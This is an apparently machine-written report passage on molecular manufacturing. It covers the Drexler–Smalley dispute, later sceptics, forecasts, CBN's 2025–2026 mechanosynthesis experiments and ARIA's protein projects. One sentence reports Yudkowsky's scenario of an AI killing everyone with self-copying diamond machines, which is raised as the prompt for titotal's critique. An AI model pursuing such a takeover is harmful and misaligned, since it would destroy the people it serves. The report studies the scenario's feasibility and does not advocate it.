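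More likely, Smalley wanted products with every atom in place but denied that robots could make them. He told Preuss, in *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*, that molecular assemblers already existed: "We call them catalysts." Drexler explained in the July letter that by atom-by-atom control he meant control over where each atom ends up in the product, whereas Smalley used the phrase for a method of making it.

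### Enzymes, water and dry chemistry

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the full exchange on 1 December 2003. It contains Drexler's April letter, Smalley's response, a second letter from Drexler and Smalley's conclusion. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced it as a debate over whether assemblers are physically possible.

Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that the same objection applied to larger building blocks, since each block contains several atoms to control. This argument has the same flaw as the original objection, because the bonds inside a block already hold its atoms together.

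Smalley then moved to a more productive subject, Drexler's statement that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. He took this to mean that an assembler would use something like an enzyme as its tool, and accepted that such a tool could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes, how it would select the right one, and how it would detect a damaged one.

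He also argued that if the tools need water, they can make only things that survive in water, which excludes crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium. If they work without water, he said, they depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". This argument matters more for control through scarce materials than the finger arguments do, because it concerns what the machine could make. An assembler confined to the chemistry of living things could not make advanced chips.

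Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. As the Foresight Institute pointed out in reply, Zaks and Klibanov reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents with almost no water. A few can act on vapours, with no liquid present. But the limit Smalley was worried about remains, because an enzyme in a dry solvent still performs the sort of reaction it evolved for, and none is known to build steel or silicon crystals.

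The other half of the dilemma was also overstated. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes. One method is chemical vapour deposition, in which gas molecules react on a surface and leave a solid layer. Dry chemistry of this kind is a large industry, but chemists lacked a general way to make such reactions happen only at one chosen site.

Drexler's answer was mechanosynthesis, which he also called "machine-phase" chemistry. It would need no enzymes or living cells, because chemical groups fixed beside the reactive molecule would reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or catalyst. He considered control, transport and breakdowns to be engineering problems more than chemical ones, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details.

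### How long is the list of workable reactions?

Smalley agreed that a reaction would occur when a robot arm pushed two molecules together, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that if some conditions gave the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list".

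This was his best point, as a rough calculation shows. Drexler argued that a machine can hold two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. If each step takes a microsecond, the molecules get about a million chances to react. The chance of success at each vibration is roughly exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the reaction's energy barrier. The wanted reaction will fail no more than once in 10¹⁵ steps if its barrier is below about 0.27 electronvolts, and an unwanted reaction will occur no more often than that if its barrier is above about 1.25 electronvolts.

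Each step therefore needs a tool that reacts very easily in one way and hardly at all in any other way within its reach. Positioning the tool keeps most of the wrong sites out of reach, but it does not prevent wrong reactions at the right site, such as a carbon group attaching in the wrong orientation or taking a hydrogen atom instead of bonding. Designers can slow the machine down, cool it, or press harder to lower the reaction's energy barrier, but they have to find a suitable combination for every step.

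Neither man settled how many combinations exist. Drexler cited the range of products that skilled chemists can already make and inferred that positional control would extend that range. This is a reason for optimism, but most of those reactions have never been tried with a tool. Smalley gave no calculation showing that the number of combinations must be small. He compared chemistry to love, which nobody can produce by pushing a boy and a girl together, and insisted that the tool would need to resemble an enzyme in a liquid. He did not discuss any of the reactions that Merkle and others had analysed. He also wrongly treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

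By the end, the disagreement was narrower than the tone suggested. Smalley had granted that some molecular tool could do precise chemistry, and Drexler had accepted that some products would be out of reach. A machine limited to a few reactions could still be useful, and its effect on any particular chokepoint depends on which reactions those are.

Freitas and Merkle add that one workable design would prove assemblers possible, while proving them impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. They are right about the logic, but a failed impossibility proof is weak evidence that anyone can build an assembler. They also note that both finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication, so neither applies to a self-copying factory of ordinary machines.

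### Money and runaway replicators

The dispute was bitter partly because each side thought the other was endangering something important. Smalley was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government launched in 2000, the same year Joy's essay warned of self-replicating machines. In a text for a government report, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged that fear of them should not hold up the programme. Baum notes that Smalley thought talk of such dangers threatened public support for the field.

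Drexler believed that the same dangers made research by the United States and its allies urgent. He warned that false reassurance would lead to a backlash, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. He also chaired the Foresight Institute, which complained that the initiative gave no money directly to molecular manufacturing. Each man's scientific position suited the funding he wanted, though this does not show that either was insincere.

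Fear of replicators also distorted the technical discussion. In a 2001 article, Smalley imagined a robot placing up to a billion atoms a second, a thousand times faster than the arms in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. At that speed, a robot of a billion atoms could copy itself every second and its population could double 60 times in a minute, while at Drexler's speed 60 doublings would take about 17 hours. Drexler and his colleagues replied that year that machines running at the higher speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

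In his last letter, Smalley still criticized the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot", although Drexler had just told him that nanofactories would contain no roaming replicators. His criticism applied more to the book he had read in 1991 than to the design Drexler was defending. Smalley also wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children", and described a visit to schools near Houston, where nearly half of the 30 best student essays had assumed that such robots were possible.

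Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both his April letter and his second contribution to the magazine. According to The New Atlantis, a version of Congress's 2003 nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final text instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. Smalley died in October 2005. In 2006, the National Research Council published a review that did consider Drexler's ideas.

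## What do the later sceptics object to?

Most sceptics since Smalley accept that a machine can make a chemical bond by positioning molecules. They doubt that anyone can do it reliably and quickly enough, and with enough different materials, to run a general-purpose factory. None of them has shown that such a factory is impossible, but their objections are stronger against a machine that makes nearly anything than against one that makes a few kinds of product.

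### What the 2006 review could not predict

Congress had ordered a study of self-assembly, but a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also considered molecular manufacturing. The Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review *A Matter of Size*, acknowledges that Drexler's arguments use accepted science. Open Philanthropy later noted that the committee found no specific technical flaw in his calculations.

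But the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such a factory could perform, its error rate, its speed or its energy efficiency. Engineers could calculate all four in theory, but the calculations described tools that did not exist. A model can show that a finished structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Drexler's ideas will work. The committee wanted experiments to settle that, and asked researchers to identify the basic steps that mattered most to the long-term goal and to attempt proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in their own right. It recommended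 funding people who could produce demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing could fairly reply that this was not a refutation, because nobody can be confident that the error rate will be too high if nobody can predict it. The committee also saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. It calculated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years.

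The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy found that the Society's discussion of the subject cited only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

### Small, stiff machines at room temperature

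Richard Jones, who had rejected Smalley's main argument, had objections of his own. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) agreed that the ribosome proves complex nanoscale assembly is possible, but doubted that scaled-down gears and motors were the way to achieve it. Freitas and Merkle replied in the Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that the difficulties he raised were known research problems, "not showstoppers". Jones answered them point by point in a 2009 blog post, *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

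One dispute was about surfaces. An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, but an atom on a bare surface has fewer, and its unused bonds can pull the surface into a new arrangement. This hardly affects a gemstone, but in a diamond ball two nanometres across, about half the atoms lie within 0.2 nanometres of the surface. Jones warned that the outer layer or two of such a ball would turn into graphite, the soft carbon in pencils. A gear that changed this way might no longer fit the next one.

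Freitas and Merkle answered that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, properly cap the surface. Jones cited simulations in which particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged themselves even at low temperatures. But a commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's article, pointed out that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond capped with hydrogen, can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. Stability evidently depends on each part's size, shape and covering, and Jones concluded that designers would have to check it by calculation or experiment. Larger parts should be more stable, because only about 3 per cent of the atoms in an arm 30 nanometres wide are near the surface.

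Jones also disputed how much friction a nanofactory would have. When two rigid crystals have atoms that do not line up, they can slide over each other with almost no resistance. Experiments have confirmed this effect, called superlubricity, and Freitas and Merkle expected it to keep friction low inside a nanofactory. Jones replied that it requires rigid surfaces, and that diamond parts a few nanometres wide would be "rather floppy" at room temperature. At a stiffness of 10 N/m, the typical thermal spread is 0.02 nanometres. For a part one nanometre wide, that is 2 per cent of its width, like a metre-wide gear shaking by two centimetres. Such shaking could let energy leak from the intended motion into heat, whereas Drexler's low figure for waste heat assumes that little energy is lost this way. Jones asked for simulations of friction in complete, realistic machines.

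Jones also thought that the designs ignored what makes biology work. In a cell, water constantly knocks molecules about, and strong surface forces make things stick. Cells exploit both. Their parts assemble themselves by drifting until they meet and binding where their shapes match, and their motors depend on random thermal motion. Freitas and Merkle replied that diamond motors would not need thermal motion. Jones agreed, but said that thermal motion would then be a nuisance the motors had to overcome.

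Much of this argument concerned medical robots inside the human body, which cannot avoid warm water, but a factory can. Jones did not rule out rigid machines that work in a very good vacuum at 3 K (about −270°C), but he wrote in the 2008 article that machines limited to cold and vacuum would have almost no economic importance. Several people in the online discussion disagreed, because a desktop factory could contain its own vacuum and refrigerator and still make products for use in an ordinary room. They have the better argument about factories that make computers or weapons.

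Jones objected that a sealed factory still has to take in feedstock. A computer chip survives in a dusty office because only electrical signals go in and out, but a nanofactory needs a steady supply of molecules from outside, and a single wrong one could react with a tool. Drexler's proposed answer is the series of selective rotors in the factory wall. Jones had seen no convincing design for an intake that lets in only the right molecules, and his objection stands because nobody has built such an intake.

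Drexler draws the opposite conclusion from biology. As Jones summarises the argument in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, cells achieve a great deal with soft materials and designs found by blind evolution, so engineers with better materials should do better still. Jones replies that evolution has adapted these soft materials very well to warm water. But dry, rigid machines have never been subject to evolution, so its success in water is little evidence of how well they would work.

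### The missing instructions

Philip Moriarty's objections come from his experience of moving molecules in a laboratory. In late 2004 he criticised a scheme by Freitas for the first steps of building diamond with a scanning probe microscope. Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied, and their correspondence grew to 56 pages, which Jones published in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*.

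Moriarty's main complaint was that nobody had written out and tested the operations that a factory would repeat. Soft Machines gives an example: uncovering one point on a surface, bonding a building block there and covering the surface again. Moriarty's more detailed version had seven steps, including putting down one tool and picking up another. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, compared the missing chemistry to a computer's machine language, the basic instructions that every program relies on. He noted that nobody had yet pulled a single hydrogen atom off a surface mechanically, which is the simplest reaction in *Nanosystems*. Experimenters had removed hydrogen with electric fields and currents, but he did not count that as mechanosynthesis.

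Another problem was that real microscope tips are much less tidy than the tools in the theory, which end in a known arrangement of atoms. Real tips also change when they touch something. Moriarty had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip instead of moving across the surface. He also argued that the tips were too wide for one of Drexler's reactions, in which two tools approach the same site at right angles. Diamond tips made with ion beams had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and he thought that even a one-nanometre radius would be too large.

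A reader named Hal defended Drexler on this point. Hal wrote that the reaction belongs to a mature factory that could make its own fine tools, so the width of present-day tips does not show that the reaction is impossible. Hal is right, but someone still has to make the first fine tool without such a factory. Moriarty complained that *Nanosystems* gave no strategy for getting from an early diamond-building device to the later stages.

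He was most sceptical about the range of products. A tool that adds a single carbon atom needs very different chemistry from one that adds a pair. He thought a set of workable reactions could exist only for a narrow range of materials, and called the claim that such machines could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed". In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he praised Drexler's choice of material in *Nanosystems* as careful and clever. He objected to people extending the scheme to almost every element.

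Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute replied, in *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues*, that the limits would depend on the stage of development and that the first machines would be very constrained. Jones responded to this kind of optimism in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, observing that when one reaction fails, defenders tend to propose another. The substitute may still make a particular product possible, but every reaction they discard takes them further from a machine that can build any stable arrangement of atoms.

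### Was diamond a dead end?

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal returned to these questions in 2023, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Titotal wrote the essay in response to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in which an AI kills everyone with self-copying diamond machines. To judge how plausible this was, titotal looked into the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle had led since the early 2000s. The group had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of its members were theorists, and titotal found no experimental papers on its publication list.

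One of those theoretical papers shows why progress was difficult. It simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms and presses the pair against diamond. The pair bonded readily to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Removing the tool and leaving the carbon behind then took about 5 electronvolts, while pulling the carbon off again took only about 3. The carbon was therefore bound more strongly to the tool than to the diamond, and a working tool needs the reverse. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. At one success in five, ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million attempts.

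The tools could also ruin each other. If two of them met, their carbon pairs could fuse, and if one touched the side of another, it could pull hydrogen off that tool. Keeping the tools apart would avoid both problems, but this would further constrain the design of a factory that needs enormous numbers of them.

Freitas, Merkle and colleagues reported better results in 2006. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, they used more than 100,000 hours of processor time to model the germanium tool on a larger surface, and the simulated tool placed the carbon successfully at both room temperature and 80 K. titotal was surprised that the carbon would reliably end up in the higher-energy state, but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. The disagreement shows why the 2006 review called for experiments.

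The experiments on diamond went badly. Moriarty, the collaboration's only experimentalist, began work in 2008 and told titotal that ten months had produced only a few blurred images of the surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, the operator can usually restore it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so his team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Flat, clean diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team switched to silicon and flipped atoms between two positions by mechanical force, but this added no material.

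titotal concluded that research on building diamond this way was "fairly dead", and guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of progress, if it ever came. The essay is convincing about the difficulty of diamond, but wrong about the state of the research. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the researchers, confirms that the original series of papers stopped in 2011. But the work had moved into a private company. A biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces it from Nanofactory Corporation, which was already active in 2008, to CBN Nano Technologies, the name it took after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017.

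In 2026 the company reported that it had mechanically removed selected hydrogen and silicon atoms and, in experiments by Cowie and colleagues, added pairs of carbon atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that repeated operations also formed bonds between carbon atoms. So Moriarty's 2005 complaint about the simplest reaction no longer holds. The biography describes the results as settling a question of feasibility. They show that the basic reactions can work, but they do not yet resolve Moriarty's doubts about other materials or Jones's about moving parts and the intake. The company also worked on silicon, the surface Moriarty recommended over diamond in 2014.

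### Forecasts and their dates

There has been no large survey of scientists on this question. Open Philanthropy based its 2015 assessment mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone. They generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how to get there. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured starting with soft materials such as DNA, though Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Moriarty preferred scanning probes.

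In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty said that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well. The lack of comment on that work from the wider field is therefore weak evidence for or against it.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as quoted by Yudkowsky | 1995 | Around 2015 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 |
| Moriarty | 2014 | Small three-dimensional objects, built atom by atom, in perhaps 30 years; advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then |
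| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Possibly within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on a route |
| Snodin | 2022 | 4–5 per cent chance by 2040; if feasible, an even chance by about 2110 |
| titotal | 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate, if ever |

The early forecasts by enthusiasts were far too optimistic. The 2015 forecast is harder to judge because the heavy investment it assumed never came. The sceptical forecasts all predate the 2026 experiments, which ought to shorten the predicted timelines somewhat.

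Snodin's estimates fall as the claim becomes more ambitious. His 20 to 70 per cent chance of feasibility covered any kind of advanced nanotechnology, including kinds that rely less on stiff machinery. For a factory close to Drexler's design, able to make a wide range of products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, his figure was only 5 to 25 per cent. His forecast for 2040 depended heavily on AI. He multiplied a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by that date, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is feasible and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then deliver it in time, which comes to about 3 per cent. The remaining 1 or 2 per cent covered success without such AI. The total would be higher for anyone who now thinks transformative AI is more likely by 2040.

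### Impossible, unsolved or not worth building?

None of these objections shows that the laws of physics forbid a nanofactory. Jones wrote that his own did not prove this, though he added that something can be physically possible and still unlikely. Moriarty's argument about materials comes closest to a claim of impossibility, because there may be no workable set of tools for some substances. If he is right, a machine that makes nearly anything cannot be built, but one that makes good carbon or silicon devices may still be possible.

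Most of the objections are about unsolved engineering problems: friction, contamination, unreliable tools, unstable surfaces and the lack of a tested way to get from one tool to trillions. Any of these could still make a particular design unworkable. titotal made this point about diamond, where one unworkable step would stop the whole process, and put the chance of a diamond factory that builds copies of itself and everything else at no more than 10 per cent. But titotal was more than 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating system more impressive than bacteria is possible if designers can use any material.

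The economic objection is that companies have little reason to fund development. Snodin saw few commercial uses for the first steps, and a commenter on titotal's essay argued that machines less rigid than Drexler's would struggle to compete with ordinary chemical reactors. This weak incentive may explain why so few people have worked on the problem, and it could delay a nanofactory for decades. It offers less protection against a group that wants to escape controls, because one that cannot buy chips at all might pay a thousand times the market price to make them.

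## What has been built, and how far is it from a factory?

By late 2026, researchers could press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a silicon surface and leave two carbon atoms there. On a well-prepared spot, this worked more than nine times in ten. Their largest published carbon pattern contained 18 atoms. Nobody had built a machine that could make its own tools, run many operations at once or produce a solid object, so mechanosynthesis did not yet threaten any chokepoint. How long that remains true depends heavily on how much AI can speed up the work.

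### A microscope turned upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Researchers have used the microscope to move single atoms since IBM's xenon experiment in 1989. In the 1990s they learned to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the tip, and later teams put single phosphorus atoms into the bare spots to make transistors. But the phosphorus arrived in gas molecules that landed in random orientations, and the method worked for only a few elements.

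The tip was another obstacle. Moriarty had complained that real tips are irregular and change when they touch something, so an experimenter rarely knows which atoms are doing the chemistry. CBN Nano Technologies, the Canadian company that continued Freitas and Merkle's work, found a way around this problem, described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). The method uses a blunt silicon tip instead of a sharp one, with tall molecules scattered over the surface below it. When the silicon passes over one of these molecules, current flows through the molecule, which acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the silicon. The silicon tip is therefore the workpiece, and the molecules are used both to image it and to work on it.

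To make the workpiece, the team etches a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres high on a silicon chip and heats the chip to 1,200°C for five minutes. This leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top. The team can reheat the chip at least a dozen times to get a fresh surface. An earlier method, pushing the tip into the sample and drawing it out under high voltage, took from a few hours to a month to produce a usable tip.

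Each tool is a single molecule. Its core is adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one of the carbons. Three legs attach it to the lower surface. An iodine atom caps a pair of carbon atoms on top. A higher voltage removes the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom.

The first experiments removed hydrogen from the silicon. The operator lines up the exposed carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom and sets the voltage to zero. The chip moves 200 picometres (0.2 nanometres) towards the molecule and withdraws, and the operator takes a new image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres deeper. In one example, the hydrogen moved to the tool on an approach of 350 picometres. According to calculations, this works without heat or current because the energy barrier that holds the hydrogen in place, about 1.2 electronvolts at a larger distance,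 disappears as the gap closes.

This is the simple reaction that Moriarty said in 2005 nobody had performed mechanically. The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts. In the other attempt, the tool apparently broke between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a wide area. They then removed a second hydrogen atom near the first in all 24 attempts.

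The team's aim was less reliable than the chemical reaction. Only 20 of the first 27 removals and 21 of the next 24 left the bare spot where the team wanted it, and about 79 per cent of all attempts succeeded in both respects. A bare spot can also hop to a neighbouring atom while the microscope is scanning, though the operator can sometimes use the same effect to move it back.

### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

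In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues used the same kind of molecule to add material. They began with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen, which makes it unreactive. The surface atoms lie in rows with shallow troughs between them. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. The mechanical method would also work for this step.

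The operator then positions an uncapped tool under the middle of the prepared site, turns off the voltage and repeats the approach in 50-picometre steps. The end carbon bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the chip withdraws, the bond between the tool's germanium and its carbon breaks. According to the team's simulations, the carbon pair then tips over the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom.

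The tool is now used up, so the operator moves the chip over a fresh molecule and starts again. The team placed nine pairs in an X this way. They also put a tool under a pair already on the surface and added a second pair to it, making a chain of four carbon atoms. Nobody had reported this structure on silicon before.

The most demanding pattern had two of these chains side by side, which took four steps:

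| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all eight atoms without an error. The last step may have the lowest rate because the site is crowded. The team suggests that the tool or the new chain sometimes bonds to the finished chain beside it. The drop could also be chance, since there were only 32 attempts. If crowding is the cause, it would be a serious problem for building solid blocks, where almost every site has close neighbours.

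Of 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of these, the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon. In another, it probably pulled out a silicon atom. Most of the rest produced features that the team could not explain and did not see again.

The reaction succeeded more often than the theory suggested. The team calculated that it takes 5.20 electronvolts to break the bond between germanium and carbon, and 5.14 to break the new bond between carbon and silicon. On those figures the tool should hold the carbon very slightly more tightly than the surface does, yet the carbon nearly always stayed on the surface. Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem did not stop the reaction, but a designer could not have predicted from the calculation that it would work so well.

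### Tools that remove silicon

In the company's June paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on silicon with no hydrogen covering. The tool left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead, and when the carbon did stay, it could settle in any of three arrangements. The team could aim for a particular structure only if it needed about five steps or fewer. Both papers used the same tool, so most of the improvement from 54 to 93 per cent probably came from preparing the site.

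The team then redesigned the tool to be better at removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more firmly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K (about −269°C) and 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At 77 K the team removed about ten silicon atoms in a row to carve an L shape. When an operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they could pick it off with another tool, which is a simple form of error correction.

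Even a perfect record of this length reveals little about very rare errors. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that a tool met the standard of Drexler's smallest assembler, one error in 100 million operations, a laboratory would need about 300 million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that would take 570 years. The machines therefore need to become much faster before anyone can measure whether they are reliable enough.

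Smalley predicted that very few reactions would be reliable. CBN's experiments have demonstrated four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon. These involve three elements, not counting the germanium and iodine in the tools. The list is still short and does not yet include any reaction for building diamond, steel or a magnet. However, changing a single atom in the core of the tool did much to make an unreliable reaction dependable, and designers may be able to add more reactions the same way.

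### From 18 atoms to a gram

Biostasis points out that these experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. The gap between them and the factory in *Nanosystems* is very large on almost every measure:

| | CBN's experiments | Drexler's design |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 K, or 77 K for removing silicon | Room temperature |
| Errors when adding carbon | About 1 in 15 for the first pair | From 1 in 10⁸ for a simple assembler to 1 in 10¹⁵ for a mature factory |
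| Speed of one tool or arm | Perhaps one placement a minute | A million operations a second |
| Number working at once | One | About 14 quadrillion, for a kilogram an hour |
| Life of a tool | One use | Reloaded continuously |
| Product | Up to 18 carbon atoms on a surface | A solid object 20 centimetres across |

If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps in a row without an error is about 0.07 per cent. A laboratory would need about 1,400 tries to get one perfect result, in which the 100 steps would have placed only 200 carbon atoms.

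Error correction would help a great deal. If the operator could spot and undo every failure, 100 good placements would take only about 107 attempts. CBN's microscope already takes an image after each step, which can reveal many errors. The repairs shown so far are modest, such as removing a stray silicon atom. Undoing a wrongly bonded carbon chain inside a crowded structure would be much harder. Stopping to inspect every atom would also make a factory far too slow.

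Speed is the larger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Placing them two at a time, at an assumed rate of one placement a minute, would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ years, more than three million times the age of the universe. The actual rate is probably slower, because the operator scans a new image after each 50-picometre increment.

Using many tips at once would shorten this, but a simple array would still be far too slow. To test their heating method, Barrera and colleagues made an array of small silicon tips about four micrometres apart. At that spacing, a square centimetre would hold about six million tips. If each tip placed one carbon pair a minute, building a gram would still take about eight billion years. The tips would also have to be level with each other to within a fraction of an atom's width, or some would crash into the surface before others reached it.

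Making a gram a day would take hundreds of billions of arms, even if each placed a million carbon pairs a second. Nobody could build that many by hand, so the first machines would have to make parts for the next ones. CBN's machine makes none of its own parts, so in the report's terms its closure is zero. Chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary glassware and let them evaporate onto the silicon, where they land at random and sometimes in the wrong position. The silicon chips are made with the same kind of processing the electronics industry uses, including patterning with ultraviolet light.

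It also has no way to reload a used tool. A factory would need a supply of molecules, a reaction that attaches a new carbon pair to each spent tool, and machinery that does this without damaging the tool. The published structures are flat patterns and short chains attached to a silicon surface, and none has a moving part. To make even a simple bearing, researchers would have to build a three-dimensional solid, cap its surface and release it from the chip. Only then could they test whether its parts slide as easily as Drexler calculated or shake and stick as Jones feared.

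A factory could contain a refrigerator, so the need for cold is less of a barrier than it might seem. But the cold makes the present results easier to achieve than they would be at room temperature. By the simple formula for thermal motion, a tool at 4 K strays only about a ninth as far as it would at 300 K. The success at 77 K is encouraging because the tool there already strays about half as far as it would at room temperature.

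Today's method would be useless to someone who wanted to avoid controls on chips. A leading AI chip has roughly 100 billion transistors, and making one change to each, at one change a minute, would take about 190,000 years. The method may be useful much sooner for devices that need only a few precisely placed atoms, such as parts of quantum computers, which Cowie and colleagues name as one of their aims.

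The Nanofactory Collaboration says that a comprehensive account of one experimental route to a working nanofactory appeared in 2025, and calls it the first known attempt of its kind. This partly answers Moriarty's complaint that nobody had explained how to get from an early device to a mature factory. However, the published experiments cover only the beginning of the route, and any step could still fail.

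CBN had been working on the problem for years before it published its three papers within seven months, so their dates make progress look faster than it was. The May paper has 47 authors, and the Canadian government helped pay for the work. This is a small effort by the chip industry's standards, so a company with a few dozen researchers can evidently lead this field, but that doesn't show that a group of that size could complete a factory.

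### Proteins can make more, with less control

The protein route has the opposite strengths. Cells and factories can already make huge numbers of identical protein molecules, each with its atoms in a predictable arrangement, but nobody can make them assemble into whatever large object a designer wants. AI has recently made the molecules themselves much easier to design. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape a protein will fold into, and newer ones design proteins not found in nature.

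Drexler says this advance has reopened his original route. His essay on AI and nanotechnology gives the next steps as combining proteins into working systems and then developing several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at those stages too, with AI determining how quickly they proceed.

In October 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, announced £50 million for 11 projects working on the next step, according to AZoM's *ARIA Backs 11 Projects with £50 m to Use Proteins as Tools* (2026). The projects are part of a programme called Universal Fabricators. Its director, Jayapurna, argues in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that AI has in effect solved the problem of predicting how one protein folds, but nobody can yet program trillions of proteins to form a large, useful structure.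 Jayapurna calls this the Protein Assembly Problem.

Each team in the programme is trying to make one kind of product, although the programme's name suggests a general-purpose fabricator. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* lists four teams working on hollow-core optical fibres, three on membranes with precisely sized pores, and four on magnets without rare-earth elements. The proteins mostly act as moulds or scaffolds for other materials. For example, a team at the University of Strathclyde is designing reusable protein moulds for glass fibres, and one at the University of Sheffield is using proteins to grow magnetic crystals, which it will set into ceramics. Some teams start with cheap proteins from milk, wool or eggs, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. None of the three challenges requires a machine like the protein box that Drexler sketched in 2015, which would move a tool from site to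 site.

Jayapurna's targets show how different this is from placing atoms with a microscope. At a minimum, a process should make more than one gram of material, or ten metres of fibre, a month, and should work in more than 70 per cent of runs. CBN's microscope would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years to make that gram. But the minimum standard allows surface roughness of up to ten nanometres, or several dozen atoms, and the more ambitious target is one nanometre. When the thesis came out, Jayapurna had not yet decided how to measure the share of proteins that end up in the right place.

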